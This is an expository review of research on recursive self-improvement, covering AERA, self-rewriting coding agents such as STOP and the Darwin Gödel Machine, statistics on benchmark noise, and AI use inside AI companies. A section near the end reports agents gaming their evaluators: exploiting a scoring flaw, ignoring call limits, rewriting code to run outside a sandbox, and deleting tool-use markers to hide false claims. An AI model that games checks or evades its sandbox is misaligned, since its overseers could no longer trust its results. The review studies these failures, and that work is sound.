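- It has to learn while it acts, because its surroundings keep changing and it can't stop work for retraining. It also has to plan and predict at the same time. Plans need up-to-date predictions, and current goals determine which of the countless possible predictions are worth making.
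- It needs a model of itself, so that it can predict its own reactions and move processor time to urgent goals.
- It has to decline gracefully. When resources run short, it should postpone or drop its less important goals and keep pursuing the rest.

These requirements mean that AERA can't offer the guarantee of a standard real-time controller, which is proven to get to every job. AERA's designers don't know in advance what its jobs will be, so they promise only a best effort and exclude missions that need strict determinism.

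### Models that predict and plan

AERA's seed contains a few top-level goals, called drives, and some hand-written models that connect the drives to things the machine can observe. For example, no sensor can detect whether the machine is meeting the drive "keep operating successfully", but a model in the seed can define a reward from the owner as evidence that it is.

The machine learns almost all of its other models. Each one is a tiny program that links two patterns, A and B. It predicts B when A occurs, and proposes A as a subgoal when B is a goal. Chains of models therefore run in both directions, from sensor readings to predictions about the drives, and from the drives to motor commands. Because each model is so small, adding or removing one has little effect on the rest.

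AERA scores each model by its record:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

A model's score is the product of frequency and confidence, the two numbers Wang uses for evidence. A model with 9 correct predictions out of 10 scores 0.82, and one with 90 out of 100 scores 0.89. A new model with one success scores 0.5, and it would need nine successes in a row to overtake the model with 90 out of 100. When a model's score falls below a first threshold, AERA stops using its predictions but keeps checking them, so the model can recover. Below a second threshold, AERA deletes the model.

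A long record makes this score slow to react. A model with 1,000 successes would need about 1,000 failures to fall below 0.5, even if the world had suddenly changed. AERA therefore also calculates a temporary score, as though the model had only a fixed amount of evidence.

### One cycle of learning

Nivel and colleagues illustrate the process with a machine that wants to reach Reykjavik University by bus.

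1. The goal activates a model that says any bus of colour *C*, line *N* and licence plate *L* goes to the university. AERA adopts finding such a bus as a subgoal. It first simulates the consequences, and drops the subgoal if a more valuable goal would suffer.
2. A yellow number 19 with the plate SX445 arrives. The model predicts that it will reach the university, and AERA sets up a monitor to check this at the deadline.
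3. The prediction comes true, so AERA records this exact bus as a favourable case. Another yellow 19, with the plate KH203, also gets there. Only the plates differ, so AERA adds a general condition: yellow, line 19, any plate. It scores 2/3.
4. A yellow 14 and a yellow 15 go elsewhere. AERA adds an unfavourable condition for yellow buses of any line, with an exception for the 19. Each general condition now accounts for two of the four journeys, so each scores 2/5.
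5. Since the plate seems irrelevant, AERA stops looking for it. The original model needs a plate and can't run, yet the machine reaches the university anyway. This unpredicted success triggers a search for a better model, and AERA builds one that uses only colour and line.

The new model has two variables instead of three and can do what would otherwise take four models, so it needs less time and memory. AERA found it by searching its recent inputs for events that preceded the success, using the rule of thumb that earlier events may cause later ones. Many models guessed this way are wrong, and AERA eventually removes them because their predictions fail. A failed prediction also triggers a search. AERA gives these searches more priority when its success rate for that kind of goal or prediction has changed a lot without explanation.

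### Sharing out processor time

Each pairing of an input with a model is a job, and AERA usually has more jobs than it can run. For jobs that make predictions, it ranks them by

priority = utility × urgency × likelihood

A direct observation has a likelihood of 1. A prediction's likelihood is the product of the reliabilities of the models that led to it, so a chain of three models, each with a reliability of 0.9, gives about 0.73. Urgency is 1 − *h*/(*h*ₘₐₓ + *U*), where *h* is the time left before the input's deadline, *h*ₘₐₓ is the longest time left for any input, and *U* is a positive constant. A model's utility is the value of the most valuable unachieved goal it has produced, relative to the highest such value for any model, so the most useful model scores 1.

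Suppose the longest deadline is 9 seconds away and *U* is 1 second. A prediction with a likelihood of 0.8 and 1 second left has an urgency of 0.9. If a model with a utility of 0.5 would process it, the job's priority is 0.36. An observation with 6 seconds left has an urgency of 0.4. If the most useful model would process it, the job's priority is also 0.4, so AERA runs the observation's job first.

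When processor time is scarce, low-ranking jobs wait, and AERA cancels them once their deadlines have passed. With more time available, it also runs more speculative jobs, including ones that may lead to new knowledge. AERA's ordinary ranking of jobs therefore lets its performance decline gracefully without a separate emergency mode.

This is metareasoning by a fixed rule. The priority resembles Russell and Wefald's value of computation, except that it doesn't subtract a penalty for the time a computation takes. This omission is reasonable because the designers split all reasoning into small jobs that take similar amounts of time. The fixed rule also ends the regress of deciding how to decide, although Nivel and colleagues don't claim that it uses the processor optimally. In *Anytime Bounded Rationality* (2015), Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues present a similar model of planning, in which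 an agent maintains several courses of action at once and revises them as its resources and knowledge change.

### Learning to interview by watching

The prototype, S1, watched two people talk over a kind of video link. Each saw the other as an avatar, with a table of objects between them. Sensors tracked their heads and arms, and existing software converted their speech into words and measurements of pitch. S1 then took over as either interviewer or interviewee.

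| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ask someone to pick up and move coloured blocks | Interview someone about recycling six objects |
| Language | A fixed set of sentence fragments | 100 words, with no grammar supplied |
| Time spent watching | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns watched | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Errors found afterwards | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, S1 started with a seed that specified what happens when it moves its hand or grabs something. S1 learned that it had to grab an object before moving it, that an interviewer can get the same result by asking, and that "there" goes with a pointing gesture. It also learned to use "it" for whichever object was receiving the most attention, as measured by job priority. In the second experiment, it also learned to put words in the right order, give suitable answers, take turns without long pauses,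 and look at or pick up an object while talking about it.

The most impressive result came when S1, acting as the interviewer, faced an interviewee who deliberately took too long over the first questions. S1 had never seen this happen, but it had watched an interviewer interrupt when time was running out. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun its time limit, so it interrupted. A machine that had only memorised a sequence of behaviour would probably not have done this.

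S1 watched until it could accurately predict all the main types of event. Its designers then recorded it in each role and checked the videos for errors. In the second experiment, they recorded tens of minutes per role. They also used t-pattern analysis, a statistical method for finding sequences of events that recur with similar timing. The most frequent pattern in the second experiment was a question followed by an answer, with similar timing whether or not S1 took part. The more complex patterns were somewhat richer when both participants were human, because S1 had a smaller repertoire.

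This is good evidence that S1 learned the interviews it watched, but the finding of no errors comes from a small sample. At the pace of the training sessions, half an hour contains about 200 turns. Even with no errors in 200 turns, S1's true error rate could be as high as 1.5%. S1 also talked only with people it had already watched, and in the first experiment these were two of its developers. Nivel and colleagues expected its skills to work with other people, because the participants had no script, but they didn't test this.

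They also didn't run a rival learning method on the same conversations, try a different kind of task, or cut S1's computing power to see whether its performance declined gradually. The analysis measured coordination more than comprehension, so a machine that had learned which answers suit which questions could do well without understanding anything about recycling.

### Task learning or recursive improvement?

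The experiments show that S1 improved at a task, but not that its gains made it better at improving. S1 watched about 470 times as many turns in the second experiment as in the first, but the second task was so much harder that we can't tell from this whether S1's learning had become faster or slower.

AERA's design does let what it learns improve how it operates. Better models help AERA choose which inputs to keep when it looks for causes, so one round of learning can make the next more efficient. AERA can also model its own operation and use the results to control itself, for example by deactivating more models when the scheduler is overloaded. Nivel and colleagues had implemented this ability, but S1 didn't use it. AERA also can't rewrite the executive, the fixed program that builds and tests its models. In Yudkowsky's terms, S1 was mostly a constant improver adding to its content.

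In a fairly simple further test, the designers could have trained one copy of S1 on several tasks and then given the same new task to that copy and a fresh one. If the experienced copy needed less observation, that would show its earlier learning had made it a better learner. If its advantage kept growing with each additional task, that would be a sign of recursion. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet shown that the design scales up, and they consider such a demonstration necessary for any general claim of bounded self-improvement.

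### Efficiency and curiosity

*Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues, 2013) considers what should motivate a limited machine besides completing its tasks. It identifies three scarce resources, which are energy, input and time. A machine is efficient if it reduces its use of energy and effective if it reduces its use of time. It learns by compressing its input, which means finding regularities that let it store the same observations in less space. Curiosity is the drive to make progress in this compression, so a curious machine has no reason to study pure noise, which can't be compressed, or a pattern it has already mastered.

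The argument is that a machine that saves time and energy on current tasks has more left for later tasks and for exploration. By exploring, it finds regularities that may help with tasks it has not yet been given. The argument assumes that the world is regular and not too hostile.

The title says that limited machines *are* motivated in this way, but the argument mainly supports advising designers to build in these drives. Omohundro made the stronger claim that self-improving systems would develop a drive for efficiency whatever their original design. Scarce resources give a machine a reason to economise, but it also has to notice how much of those resources its activities use and have time to look for savings.

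Knowing how to do something isn't enough to do it quickly. In Steunebrink and colleagues' example, a beginner ties a shoelace correctly in ten seconds and needs practice, not more knowledge, to do it in three. AERA's version of practice is self-compilation. It finds chains of models that have proved useful and reliable, translates them into faster C++ code, and moves the originals to disk. If compiling a chain takes ten minutes and saves a tenth of a second per use, AERA recovers that time after 6,000 uses. Reliability matters because AERA can't adjust the compiled code piece by piece, and has to go back to the originals if the code starts to fail. As with the compiler that compiles itself, the gain for any one skill soon runs out, but AERA can use the time it saves to learn others.

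The same paper divides a machine's activity into work, play and dream. During work the machine uses what it knows. During play it explores, with a person nearby to stop it from doing damage. When nobody can supervise it, it disconnects from the world and "dreams", processing stored events, compiling skills and inventing goals for the next period of play. This is a practical answer to when a system should study itself, because it schedules much of the self-study for hours when the machine couldn't work anyway. But the paper reports no experiments, and it states that AERA had no method for exploring. S1 learned only from surprises, so it couldn't experiment to uncover a hidden cause.

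### Growth in place of proof

*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016), a chapter in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence*, turned AERA's method into a general alternative to proof, which Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had relied on. It raises the familiar objections to proof: unreliable assumptions, Löb's theorem and the length of the search.

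They call the alternative experience-based AI, or EXPAI. In his 2017 talk, Steunebrink described the changes such a system makes to itself as fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. A new piece of knowledge starts with a low rating. The system can use it to make predictions straight away, but can't use it to propose goals until experience has supported it. The system can therefore test a change while it keeps working, though the test uses some computing power. The system in the earlier example lost an hour of output for every hour of testing.

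Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber argue that such a system must be a recursive self-improver. All of its behaviour comes from small pieces of knowledge, which it adds, deletes and compresses throughout its life, while its curiosity keeps providing useful experience. If the world has regularities to find, the system will improve itself. They conclude that this improvement is recursive because the system always uses its best current knowledge to gain more.

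The last step is the weakest. Using knowledge to acquire more knowledge creates a feedback loop, but without something like Chalmers's premise of proportionate gains, each cycle may add less than the one before.

The argument for safety has limits too. A low initial rating reduces the immediate harm from a bad addition, but not harm that appears much later. Accurate predictions can also lead to bad choices. A model might correctly predict that a shortcut saves time while nothing in the system predicts what the shortcut will damage. The system can then delete the model, but it can't undo the damage. Experience is a good test when mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. EXPAI forbids the system to make changes to its motivation, where a mistake might be permanent, rather than testing them by experience.

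People therefore have to judge whether the system's goals and values are developing well. The chapter proposes a "test theory" for this, in which a person sets a task, evaluates the result and decides what to do next, such as deploy the system, teach it more or scrap it. The tests should pressure the system with tasks it can complete only by nearly breaking its constraints. They should also probe its understanding. A system that sees a picture of an upside-down table, for example, demonstrates more understanding by explaining that it would work as a table if somebody turned it over than by just answering "yes" when asked whether it is a table. People would have to do much of this testing before the system became able to deceive them.

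### AERA and language models

The 2016 chapter called AERA a proof of concept and predicted that better systems would replace it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, supported the work on teaching and testing with a recommended grant of $196,650. According to *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016), a major obstacle is that the method requires extensive in-person work with the machine, much like bringing up a child. By 2022, two of AERA's designers were proposing a different design in *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022), which also rejected the widespread idea that large language models had made AGI imminent.

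The need for personal teaching probably explains much of why language model developers took a different approach. They could use enormous amounts of existing text, while S1 needed 20 hours of live, motion-tracked conversation to master interviews with a vocabulary of 100 words. AERA's designers also had to write a seed for each new domain, and its models could learn only linear relationships directly. In the same 2016 volume, Pei Wang and Xiang Li credit the success of neural networks to better algorithms, more data and more powerful hardware. But they argue that general intelligence needs learning that reorganises the whole system through experience, as AERA's does.

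One of AERA's main advantages is that it can add a small piece of knowledge, rate it and remove it if it fails. Nobody can easily do this with a language model, because its knowledge is spread across billions of weights, but the code around the model is easier to change. *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that edit their own code, run a test suite and keep the version that passes more tests. Like AERA, these agents learn by trial, but they test whole programs, and they rely on a test suite where AERA checks its predictions against what happens in the world. Shen and colleagues observe that such agents usually improve for a while and then level off, at a point that depends partly on how well their tests measure improvement.

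## Experiments in which language-model agents rewrite themselves

Researchers can test each new version of a coding agent that edits its own harness on hundreds of ready-made programming tasks, an advantage AERA lacked. But the tests cost money and give noisy scores, so someone has to decide how many to run on each version. In most experiments so far, the language model stays fixed and only the code around it changes.

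### A program that improves programs

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a function that scores it, asks GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is itself a piece of code, so it can take itself as input:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

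Here *I*ₜ is the improver after *t* rounds and *L* is the language model. The function *û* scores an improver by the average quality of its solutions to a set of ordinary tasks. An improver can therefore raise its score only by getting better at improving other programs.

The main task was a puzzle in which the program had to predict the labels of new ten-bit strings. Each label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain unknown positions is odd or even, and some of the example labels are wrong. Over five runs with GPT-4, average performance on unseen puzzles rose during the first three rounds, though individual runs sometimes got worse from one round to the next.

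Zelikman and colleagues then tried one of the better improvers on five other tasks. Its solutions scored 75% on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, compared with 21% for the original improver's. On a problem about assigning facilities to locations, the score rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. GPT-4's rewrites used well-known search methods, such as keeping several good solutions instead of one, or accepting fewer risky changes as the budget ran down.

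The same loop lowered the average performance of two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more. These results fit Yudkowsky's warning about starting from an unintelligent core. STOP also keeps only its latest improver, so one bad round can make later rounds worse.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) dealt with bad rounds of self-modification by keeping an archive of agents. The first agent was a small Python program built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. Agents could change their own prompts, tools and workflow, but not the model, the tests or the rules for managing the archive.

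One cycle on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues from Python projects, works like this:

1. **Choose a parent.** Each agent in the archive has a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*), where α is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. Its chance of selection is proportional to this weight. An agent that scores 50% and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of an untried agent that scores 20%.
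2. **Propose a change.** Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and describes one general improvement to the agent.
3. **Make the change.** The parent receives this description as a programming task and edits a copy of its own code.
4. **Test the child.** It first attempts 10 tasks, to check that it can still edit code, and then 50 more. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two agents, it attempts another 140.
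5. **Keep it if it works.** Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The system produced 80 child agents, about half of which still worked. The run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20% for the first agent and close to the 51% solved by the best human-designed open-source agent. It could view part of a file, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a task before choosing among them. Two of its ancestors had scored below their own parents, so keeping only agents that improved on their parents would have ended this line before it produced the best agent.

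Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the design removed. The Polyglot column gives scores on 50 tasks in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

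The archive seems to matter most, since without it the system made no progress on Polyglot. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the full system cost more than twice as much to run on SWE-bench as either the version without an archive or the one in which the first agent makes every modification.

The improvements partly carried over to other models. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the first agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the best agent scored 59.5%. But the best agent from the Polyglot run, which had used o3-mini, barely outperformed the first agent when both ran on Claude models. It scored 33.3% against the first agent's 32.0% with one Claude model, and 36.8% against 35.6% with another. Some of its changes may only have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini.

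### What sixty tasks can show

If an agent has a chance *p* of solving each task, its score on *n* independent tasks has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which is the typical distance between its score and *p*. For *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 60, this is about 6.5 percentage points. Two equally good agents would differ by ten points or more about 30% of the time.

Small improvements are therefore very expensive to detect. Suppose researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of noticing a real gain. To compare versions with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent trials each version needs is about

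*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a gain from 50% to 53%, this comes to about 4,400 trials per version. Zhang, Hu and colleagues paid about $350 for every 60 SWE-bench tasks, so testing a single version this thoroughly would cost more than $25,000, more than they spent on their entire run. Detecting a gain from 20% to 50% takes only about 36 trials per version. Their system's overall progress is therefore far too large to be noise, but nobody could say with confidence whether most of the individual changes helped.

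Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because a hard task then counts against both. If the new version wins on 9% of tasks, loses on 6% and ties on the rest, about 1,300 shared tasks are enough to detect the 3-point difference. SWE-bench Verified has only 500. Repeating those tasks would make the comparison on them more precise, but would not show how the versions would do on others.

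Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates adds another error. If 40 agents each solve exactly half of all possible tasks, the best score among them on a 60-task test will average about 64%, purely by luck. That score would look like a 14-point gain even though no agent had improved.

Further testing only partly corrects this if the final score includes the original tasks. An agent that scored 64% by luck on its first 60 tasks and then 50% on another 140 would finish with 54%. Scoring the finalists only on new tasks would remove the bias.

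The Polyglot results probably contain an error of this kind. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the full benchmark doesn't seem to be harder. The gain was therefore 24 points on the search tasks but 16.5 on the full benchmark. Luck may explain some of the difference, and the agents may also have adapted to the particular tasks whose logs they learned from.

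A small test is still worthwhile when it could reveal a large failure. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent that trained a small model to answer difficult science questions. The agent tested its first trained model on 20 questions, and the model scored zero because it had learned to copy the instructions instead of answering. After the agent corrected the training data, the final model scored 30.1% on the full test, with a standard error of 2.2 points. On 20 questions, the standard error would have been about 10 points, which is small enough to detect a broken model but far too large to rank two working ones.

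The Darwin Gödel Machine's staged tests use the same principle, which also underlies Russell and Wefald's concept of the value of computation. Ten tasks are enough to reject an agent that can no longer edit code, and only agents with a real chance of becoming the best are worth testing on 200.

### When good agents have poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring parents because its designers assumed that agents that code better are also better at rewriting themselves. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption in their work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine. After each search ended, they compared the scores that had guided it with how well each agent's best descendant did.

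An agent's score correlated only weakly with how well its descendants did. For the scores that guide the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, with more weight given to agents that had more test results. SICA, an earlier agent, edits its entire codebase and, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, always uses its best version to make the next modification. Its correlations were 0.44 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.27 on Polyglot. Even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how well descendants do.

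The result shows that a search shouldn't rely heavily on a parent's measured score. It doesn't prove that coding ability and the ability to self-improve are only loosely related, because random errors in the scores of parents and descendants account for part of the low correlation between them.

Wang and colleagues instead pool each agent's results with those of all its descendants, a group that biologists call a *clade*. The estimate of an agent's promise is

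successes in the clade / tests in the clade

Suppose agent A solves 5 of its 10 tasks and its descendants solve 8 of 40, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its descendants solve 26 of 40. The Darwin Gödel Machine would rate A higher on performance because A solved more tasks itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine pools each agent's results with those of its descendants, which gives 13/50 (26%) for A and 30/50 (60%) for B, so it would usually modify B. Estimates pooled this way had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best descendant's score, even when Wang and colleagues excluded that descendant's branch from the calculation.

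Pooling also makes better use of scarce tests, since each result informs the estimates for a whole line of ancestors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine saves more tests by choosing them one at a time. In the older designs, an agent that fails its first nine tasks still takes the rest of its batch, even though an agent that can solve half of all tasks would fail nine in a row only once in 512 attempts. The new design uses *Thompson sampling*, which randomly draws a plausible success rate for each agent based on its record so far and picks the agent with the highest draw. The draws for an agent with a short record vary widely, so it still gets picked sometimes.

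The design also has a rule for when to make a new agent instead of testing existing ones. It adds an agent whenever *N*^0.6 is at least the number of agents it already has, where *N* is the number of tests so far. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. If every agent took 60 tests, 800 tests would cover only 13 agents.

Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same first agent and a budget of 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the modifications and the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks.

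| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Kept failing after 360 tests | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by 34 tasks to 32 on SWE-bench and by about two tasks on Polyglot. Gaps this small are almost no evidence of which system finds better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's saving in processor time is much larger and more convincing, though some of it comes from running tests and modifications in parallel.

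A longer run is better evidence that the method works. With 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 unseen tasks from a related benchmark, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, a gain of 11 tasks. With the same model, SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, solved one task fewer than the improved agent.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true long-run value of each clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. But the result assumes that testing takes no time and proofs use no resources, so only the modifications themselves count against the system's limit. These assumptions leave out the time and computation that make the choice hard for a limited system, and the practical design is useful mainly because it accounts for what testing requires.

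### Measuring the ability to improve

A better score on programming tasks, like S1's success at interviews, doesn't show that an agent has become better at *improving* agents. To measure that, researchers can give an old improver and a new one the same starting program and the same number of attempts, then compare the results.

STOP comes close to this because it scores an improver by how well it improves other programs. So the 3-SAT result, for example, is a gain in the ability to improve solutions. But Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that is better at ordinary tasks may not be better at rewriting itself.

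The evidence from the Darwin Gödel Machine is less direct. The full system reached 50% on SWE-bench, while the version in which the first agent made every modification reached 39%, which suggests that later agents were better at making modifications. A more direct measure is the share of children that still worked, which was 51.3% (41 of 80) in the full system and 32.5% (26 of 80) when the first agent made every modification. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. Agents that had improved at coding seem to have broken their own code less often, although children that work aren't necessarily improvements.

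Even so, a model outside the agent wrote the proposals, following instructions that the agent couldn't edit. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) found that self-improving agents mostly relied on such fixed loops designed by people, and argued that agents would need to evaluate and adapt how they learn.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the improvement step editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The language model, the tests and the main rules for choosing parents remain fixed. The first hyperagents learned to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper and to design rewards for training a simulated robot. Over five runs of 100 cycles each, the median score on unseen papers rose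 from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing AI reviewer. When the original meta agent made every change, the median stayed at 0.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then measured the ability to improve directly. They froze a meta agent, gave it 50 attempts to produce a better task agent in an unfamiliar field, the grading of solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and recorded the gain in test score. By swapping each part separately, they could tell which one was responsible:

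| Meta agent | Task agent at the start | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 |
| Original | From earlier runs | 0.10 |
| From earlier runs | Original | 0.62 |
| From earlier runs | From earlier runs | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the experienced meta agent, which had never worked on mathematics. It had learned to record each version's scores and store notes on what had gone wrong, so that later changes could build on earlier ones. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers had adapted by hand to the earlier fields, produced no gain in the same test.

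This is the most direct evidence in any of these experiments that a system improved its ability to improve. The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The task agents started at zero because they answered in the wrong format, though their underlying model may have been able to grade proofs reasonably well. A meta agent that had learned to check the output format could have produced much of the 0.62 gain with one simple correction.

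The gains also didn't clearly compound. When hyperagents could keep rewriting both parts of themselves for 200 cycles, those that started with experience reached 0.64 and the others reached 0.61. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the experience may have provided only a head start. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they haven't established self-accelerating improvement. They could test for it by measuring the gain from 50 attempts for several successive generations of meta agents, always from the same starting program, and checking whether that gain kept growing.

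### From the harness to the model

Agents can also work on the software and data used to train language models. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a language model to edit a program repeatedly and scores the results automatically. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that AlphaEvolve searches for better scheduling rules, mathematical procedures and low-level hardware code, and has found a faster way to multiply matrices. Chen and colleagues list AlphaEvolve among the systems whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development.

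AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models and has improved some of the software that trains them, which creates a feedback loop. Its evaluator is unusually good because a computer can check that the new code gives correct answers and time how fast it runs. But a single speedup adds little to the loop. If each discovery cut the cost of training by 1%, Google would need about 70 of them to halve that cost.

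Shi and colleagues at Amazon automated a different part of the process, *post-training*, which turns a general language model into one that is good at particular tasks. Their agents post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model entered in an NVIDIA competition based on logic puzzles. People prepared and checked the initial training setup, then left the system alone for four rounds.

In each round, eight identical agents each copied this setup. One ran its copy almost unchanged to measure noise, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change to the data or training method. Another agent then read all the results and rewrote the search plan for the next round, but it could not edit its own basic rules. An earlier design divided the work among specialists that built on each other's unfinished results. It failed because random variations accumulated along with the intended changes and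 made the results impossible to compare.

The system tracked both an internal score and its position on the competition's public leaderboard:

| Round | Main approach | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Setup written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Adjust basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combine the successful changes | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raise the weakest area, equations | 0.93 | 0.85 |
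| 4 | Rebalance the data and choose models differently | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3 the internal score rose by nine points but the leaderboard score by only one. The agents had raised the score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, which hardly helped in the competition. When they gave those puzzles less weight, the internal puzzle score fell but the leaderboard score didn't. The system then looked for changes that would improve the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one. It finished eighth of about 4,000 entries, one point behind the leader.

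Shi and colleagues regard this reversal as evidence of "discovery, not only optimisation". The system did work out which puzzles were misleading it and what to try instead. But its fixed rules already gave the leaderboard priority over the internal score and required it to monitor the gap between them, so it didn't discover for itself that its metric might be wrong. With only the internal score, it would have had every reason to rate round 3 as its most successful. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this was still bounded self-refinement, because the leaderboard was a fixed outside evaluator.

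The campaign also ran only once, and its later leaderboard gains were a single point each. Each trial was a long training run on expensive chips, so the system couldn't repeat trials to average out the noise, as it could have with a small model. Every round started from the same base model, and lessons carried over only through the search plan. The newly trained model did not take over the research.

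Other attempts at automatic post-training have gone much worse. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports how four small models scored on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, after agents trained them. The models averaged between 0% and 3.3%, depending on the agent and its tools. The base models averaged 1.7% before this training, and the developers' own post-trained versions averaged 29%. Shi and colleagues' system may therefore owe much of its success to the working setup that people gave it.

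### Agents that gamed their evaluators

A-Evolve-Training's internal score became misleading even though no agent had tampered with it. In other experiments, agents found ways to score well without doing the task. One of STOP's programs returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and a flaw in the scoring function gave it an accuracy of over 1,000%. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce limits on how often programs could call the model, programs that ignored the limits did better, so the improver selected them.

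They also asked GPT-4 for 10,000 rewrites of the improver and checked how many would run code outside its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. About 0.4% would have, usually with a comment that this was more efficient. An explicit warning in the code didn't reduce the rate.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found a clearer case when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop agents from claiming to have used tools that they hadn't. Their checker relied on markers that the software added to the log whenever an agent used a tool. One agent made fewer false claims and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checker could no longer detect false claims. The agents couldn't see the checking code during this run, and such cheating was more common when they could.

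The selection that rewards lucky agents also rewards ones that cheat. If 0.4% of modifications contained a way to cheat, a run of 150, like that one, would have about a 45% chance of producing at least one. If cheating gives the highest score, the search will then rank that agent above every honest one. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the cheating agent would pass those too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept their final test tasks hidden from the agents, but they note that this prevents only direct leaks, and agents can still game the scores that guide the search.

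## Measurements inside AI companies

Unlike most of those experiments, the work inside AI companies changes the language model itself. The companies use each model to help build the next one, with far more computing power and thousands of real research tasks. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much their models help, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. Most of the figures measure how much work AI does or how well it does it, and only a few measure how fast the resulting models improve. The speed of improvement matters most for recursive self-improvement, but it is also the hardest to attribute to AI.

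### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

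Some of the extra code comes from work that nobody would have done by hand. In April Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic had long put off this kind of work, so the fixes were probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains this as 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight hours of human work, summed across all agents running at once, including those that other agents started. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that spends eight hours solving the problem, so the figure measures how heavily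 researchers use agents but not how much research they get from them.

OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

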